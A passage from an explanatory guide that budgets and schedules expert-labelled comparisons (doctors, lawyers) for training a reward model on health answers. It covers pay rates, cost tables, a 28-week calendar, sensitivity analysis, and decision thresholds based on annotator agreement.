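| Liu and colleagues | Comparison, often with AI tools | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| *ProMedical* | Medical comparison with rubric checks | About 30 minutes | $4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Legal comparison or rubric score | 4.8 minutes on average | About $16 |
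| *JHealthBench-L* | Health case, with one author and two reviewers | 60 minutes planned | About 11,000 yen |

A budget should use average times, not medians, because a team that pays experts by the hour also pays for the slow judgements. The lawyers' median was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score, but the average over both kinds of task was 4.8 minutes because some judgements took much longer. That average already excludes 56 records of more than 30 minutes.

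### What doctors and lawyers earn

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and up to $120 an hour for software engineers to train AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI labs, offers doctors $130 to $150 an hour in an undated listing, *Medical Expert*.

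Pay also depends heavily on the platform. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs tracks rates advertised on public job boards. On December 4, 2026, the median advertised rate for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another, and the median for law ranged from $20 to $141. Some platforms hire in countries where wages are lower. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal AI in China, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour.

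A team that hires through a platform pays more than the experts receive. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts contractors' pay at 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. If that share applied to a small project, $120,000 of expert pay would mean a bill of $171,000 to $200,000.

### The example budget

Suppose a small team is building a reward model for answers to adults' everyday health questions. Experts compare pairs of answers generated by the team's current policy. No patients take part. Every value in this table is assumed.

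| Item | Assumed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 5,000 comparisons, one expert each | Enough to draw a learning curve |
| Test set | 1,000 pairs, three experts each | A margin of error of about 3 points |
| Time per judgement | 6 minutes | Slightly above the lawyers' average |
| Expert pay | $150 an hour | The top of Mercor's range for doctors |
| Expert time | Ten experts, 5 hours a week each | Practising doctors have little spare time |
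| Team | Two people at $3,000 a week each | A round figure for illustration |
| Ethics review | 4 weeks | Longer than most exempt reviews at Boston University |
| Recruitment | 4 weeks | Only ten experts to find |

The training set takes 5,000 × 6 minutes, or 500 hours, and costs $75,000. The test set takes 1,000 × 3 × 6 minutes, or 300 hours, and costs $45,000. Together they take 800 hours and cost $120,000. A training comparison costs $15 and a test pair $45. Ten experts who each work five hours a week provide 50 hours weekly, so the work takes 16 weeks.

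The team also has to pay for a pilot before the main collection and for a check of the trained policy at the end. The pilot starts with a 90-minute training session for all ten experts. Three experts then judge each of 100 pairs, the team revises the rubric, and three experts judge each of 100 new pairs. For the final check, experts compare the new policy's answers with the old one's on 400 prompts. These sizes are also assumed.

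| Work | Judgements | Expert hours | Expert pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, including the training session | 600 | 75 | $11,250 |
| Test set | 3,000 | 300 | $45,000 |
| Training set | 5,000 | 500 | $75,000 |
| Final check | 400 | 40 | $6,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 915 | $137,250 |

With 9,000 judgements, each extra minute per judgement adds 150 hours, $22,500 and three weeks. The six-minute assumption is therefore the most important one to check. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an average of seven minutes to compare two long answers, even after the researchers excluded outliers. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues took four minutes to rate a single answer.

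The budget also assumes that the team can use every label. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics for grading medical notes, but only 3,060 passed an automatic check. Comparisons are simpler to produce, but some will still be unusable. The team therefore sets aside a reserve of about $43,000, which brings the assumed limit on expert pay to $180,000.

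The team could save money on the test set by asking a third expert only when the first two disagree, much as Philipp and colleagues did. Assuming two experts agree 70% of the time, each pair needs an average of 2.3 judgements instead of 3, which saves 70 hours and $10,500. The majority label is always the same as with three experts, but the team learns less about which pairs are disputed.

The second change is to have annotators also mark the passages they like and dislike, which gets more information from each training comparison. When CH-Wang and colleagues tried this, each comparison took only 36 seconds longer. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and a policy trained on these rewrites did better than one trained on the plain comparisons. For 5,000 comparisons, the marking would add 50 hours and $7,500. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the policy directly, so their results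 don't show how much a reward model would gain.

### The calendar

| Stage | Weeks | What must be ready first |
|---|---|---|
| Write the protocol, prompts and draft rubric | 1–2 | Nothing |
| Ethics review | 3–6 | Protocol |
| Recruit and screen the experts | 3–6 | Draft rubric |
| Build the rating tool and generate answers | 3–6 | Prompts |
| Pilot and rubric revision | 7–9 | Ethics decision, experts and rating tool |
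| Label the test set | 10–15 | Final rubric |
| Label the training set | 16–25 | Test set |
| Train the reward model and the policy | 26–27 | All the comparisons |
| Final check by experts | 28 | Trained policy |

The project takes 28 weeks. At $6,000 a week, the team's time costs $168,000, which is more than the experts cost. Experts and staff together cost about $305,000, excluding computing and any platform fees.

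Ethics review, recruitment and work on the rating tool can overlap, but the pilot can't start until all three are done. The team should ask the ethics board whether it may advertise for experts before the review is finished. If it may not, recruitment starts in week 7 and the project finishes four weeks later.

Four weeks is a reasonable allowance for finding ten experts. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), which trained a medical language model, recruited 160 physicians in two months. But 90% of them were residents, who are still in training, and senior specialists may be harder to find.

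The rubric has to be final before week 10, because changing it later would make the new labels inconsistent with the old ones. The experts label the test set before the training set so that the team can measure its reward model's progress while the training labels come in. The experts have nothing to do in weeks 26 and 27, so the team should book them for week 28 in advance.

### Changing one assumption at a time

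Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. The total includes the team's own time.

| Change | Expert pay | Finish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $137,000 | Week 28 | $305,000 |
| 12 minutes per judgement | $272,000 | Week 46 | $548,000 |
| Five experts leave in week 10 and nobody replaces them | $137,000 | Week 45 | $407,000 |
| Five experts leave in week 10 and replacements start five weeks later | $138,000 | Week 31 | $324,000 |
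| A second on-policy round | $192,000 | Week 38 | $420,000 |
| Ten times fewer training comparisons | $70,000 | Week 19 | $184,000 |

Doubling the time per judgement causes the longest delay, 18 weeks, and nearly doubles expert pay. Losing half the experts delays the finish by 17 weeks if nobody replaces them, but by only about 3 weeks if a replacement group takes over. A short waiting list of screened experts is therefore a cheap precaution.

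The budget for the second round allows for 2,500 new training comparisons and 250 new test pairs, all comparing the new policy's answers. Labelling them takes seven weeks, training takes two, and repeating the final check takes one. If the ethics board has not already approved repeated rounds, the team must also wait for an amendment. A cheaper plan is to split the original 5,000 comparisons between two rounds and keep some of the test pairs for the new policy. This adds only about two weeks, during which the experts wait for the first round of training to finish.

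The tenfold saving cuts the training comparisons from 500 hours to 50, but the test set still takes 300, so the main collection takes seven weeks instead of 16. Even seven weeks is optimistic, because collecting 500 comparisons in batches of 64, as in the DeepMind experiment, takes eight batches. Assuming two working days per batch, the training comparisons would take just over three weeks instead of one. The saving was also measured with a simulated judge, so it is weak evidence that 500 human comparisons would be enough here.

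Another way to finish sooner is to hire experts who can work more hours a week. Fortune (2026) reports that some Mercor contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, at an average of $86 an hour. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each per day. At $86 an hour, that is roughly 11 hours of work a week.

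Mercor's listing for doctors asks for at least 20 hours a week. Ten experts working those hours could finish the main collection in 4 weeks instead of 16, which would save $72,000 of the team's time. Even if they charged $200 an hour instead of $150, their pay would rise by only about $46,000. But doctors with 20 free hours a week may see fewer patients than others, and long sessions may make their judgements less careful.

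### Decision points

#### After the pilot

The pilot should measure how often two experts agree, how long each judgement takes and how often they prefer the longer answer. If experts share a standard and make independent mistakes, n labels with an agreement rate of a carry as much signal as n(2a − 1) perfect ones.

| Agreement between two experts | One label is right | Majority of three is right | 5,000 labels equal this many perfect ones |
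|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 2,300 |
| 65% | 77% | 87% | 1,500 |
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 1,000 |
| 55% | 66% | 73% | 500 |

The thresholds that follow are assumed, and another team might reasonably choose different ones.

- At 70% or more, the team starts the main collection.
- Below 70%, it looks for the cause, revises the rubric and tests the new version on the second 100 pairs.
- If agreement is still between 60% and 70%, it goes ahead but moves money from the training set to the test set.
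- If agreement is still below 60%, it stops the project or narrows the questions it covers.

The team would stop because of the cost. At 60% agreement, it would need 11,500 training comparisons to get the signal that 5,000 provide at 73%. Collecting them would cost $172,500 and take 23 weeks. Even 11,500 comparisons would not help if the experts hold different standards.

Moving money from training comparisons to the test set makes the test labels more reliable. At 65% agreement, the three experts will split two to one on about 525 of the 1,000 test pairs. Having two more experts label each of those pairs takes 105 hours and costs $15,750, which would buy 1,050 training comparisons. It raises the share of test pairs with a correct majority label from 87% to about 92%.

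One hundred pairs give a margin of error of 6 to 7 points on the agreement rate. If the result is close to a threshold, another 100 pairs cost $4,500, which is little compared with the $120,000 that depends on the decision.

The team may also have to change the plan if judgements take too long. With a limit of $180,000 on expert pay, it can afford an average of just under eight minutes per judgement. At 12 minutes, the money would cover the pilot, the test set and the final check, but only about 1,900 training comparisons. The team would then have to find more money, shorten the answers or drop some topics.

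The team should also check whether fast judgements favour longer answers. When Yang and colleagues asked lawyers to compare work written to three levels of quality, the lawyers chose the better version 67% of the time. Rubric scoring took more than twice as long and ranked the better version higher only 54% of the time. But the better versions were usually longer, and a follow-up test linked about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance to length. If the longer answer wins most of the pilot pairs, the team should add pairs of equal length and see whether the experts still agree on a winner.

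#### Halfway through the training set

By the end of week 20, the team has 2,500 training comparisons. It can train one reward model on half of them and another on all of them, then test both on the 1,000 test pairs. Assuming the two models disagree on 15% of the pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of 2.4 points. If doubling the training data improves accuracy by more than that, the team has a good reason to continue.

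If the gain is smaller, the team can't tell whether the curve is flat. It should then use the next 1,000 labels for new test pairs, each labeled by one expert, which reduces the margin to about 1.7 points. If there is still no clear gain, the team should look for another problem, such as a weak starting model, before it buys the last 1,500 comparisons. Skipping those comparisons would save $22,500 and three weeks. The 1,000 new test pairs can go into the training set once the team has made its decision.

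Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million curated pairs adds less than about 0.3 points to the average benchmark score, a gain too slight for a small project to measure.

#### Before a second round

If experts prefer the new policy in the final check, the team can consider a second round. First, it should have experts compare 300 pairs of the new policy's answers, one expert per pair, which takes 30 hours and costs $4,500. It then measures the reward model's accuracy on these pairs and on the original test set, using one expert's label per pair for both. If accuracy has fallen from 70% to 60%, the old comparisons no longer cover what the policy writes, and a second round is probably worth the $55,000 in expert pay. If accuracy has hardly changed, the team can skip the second round.
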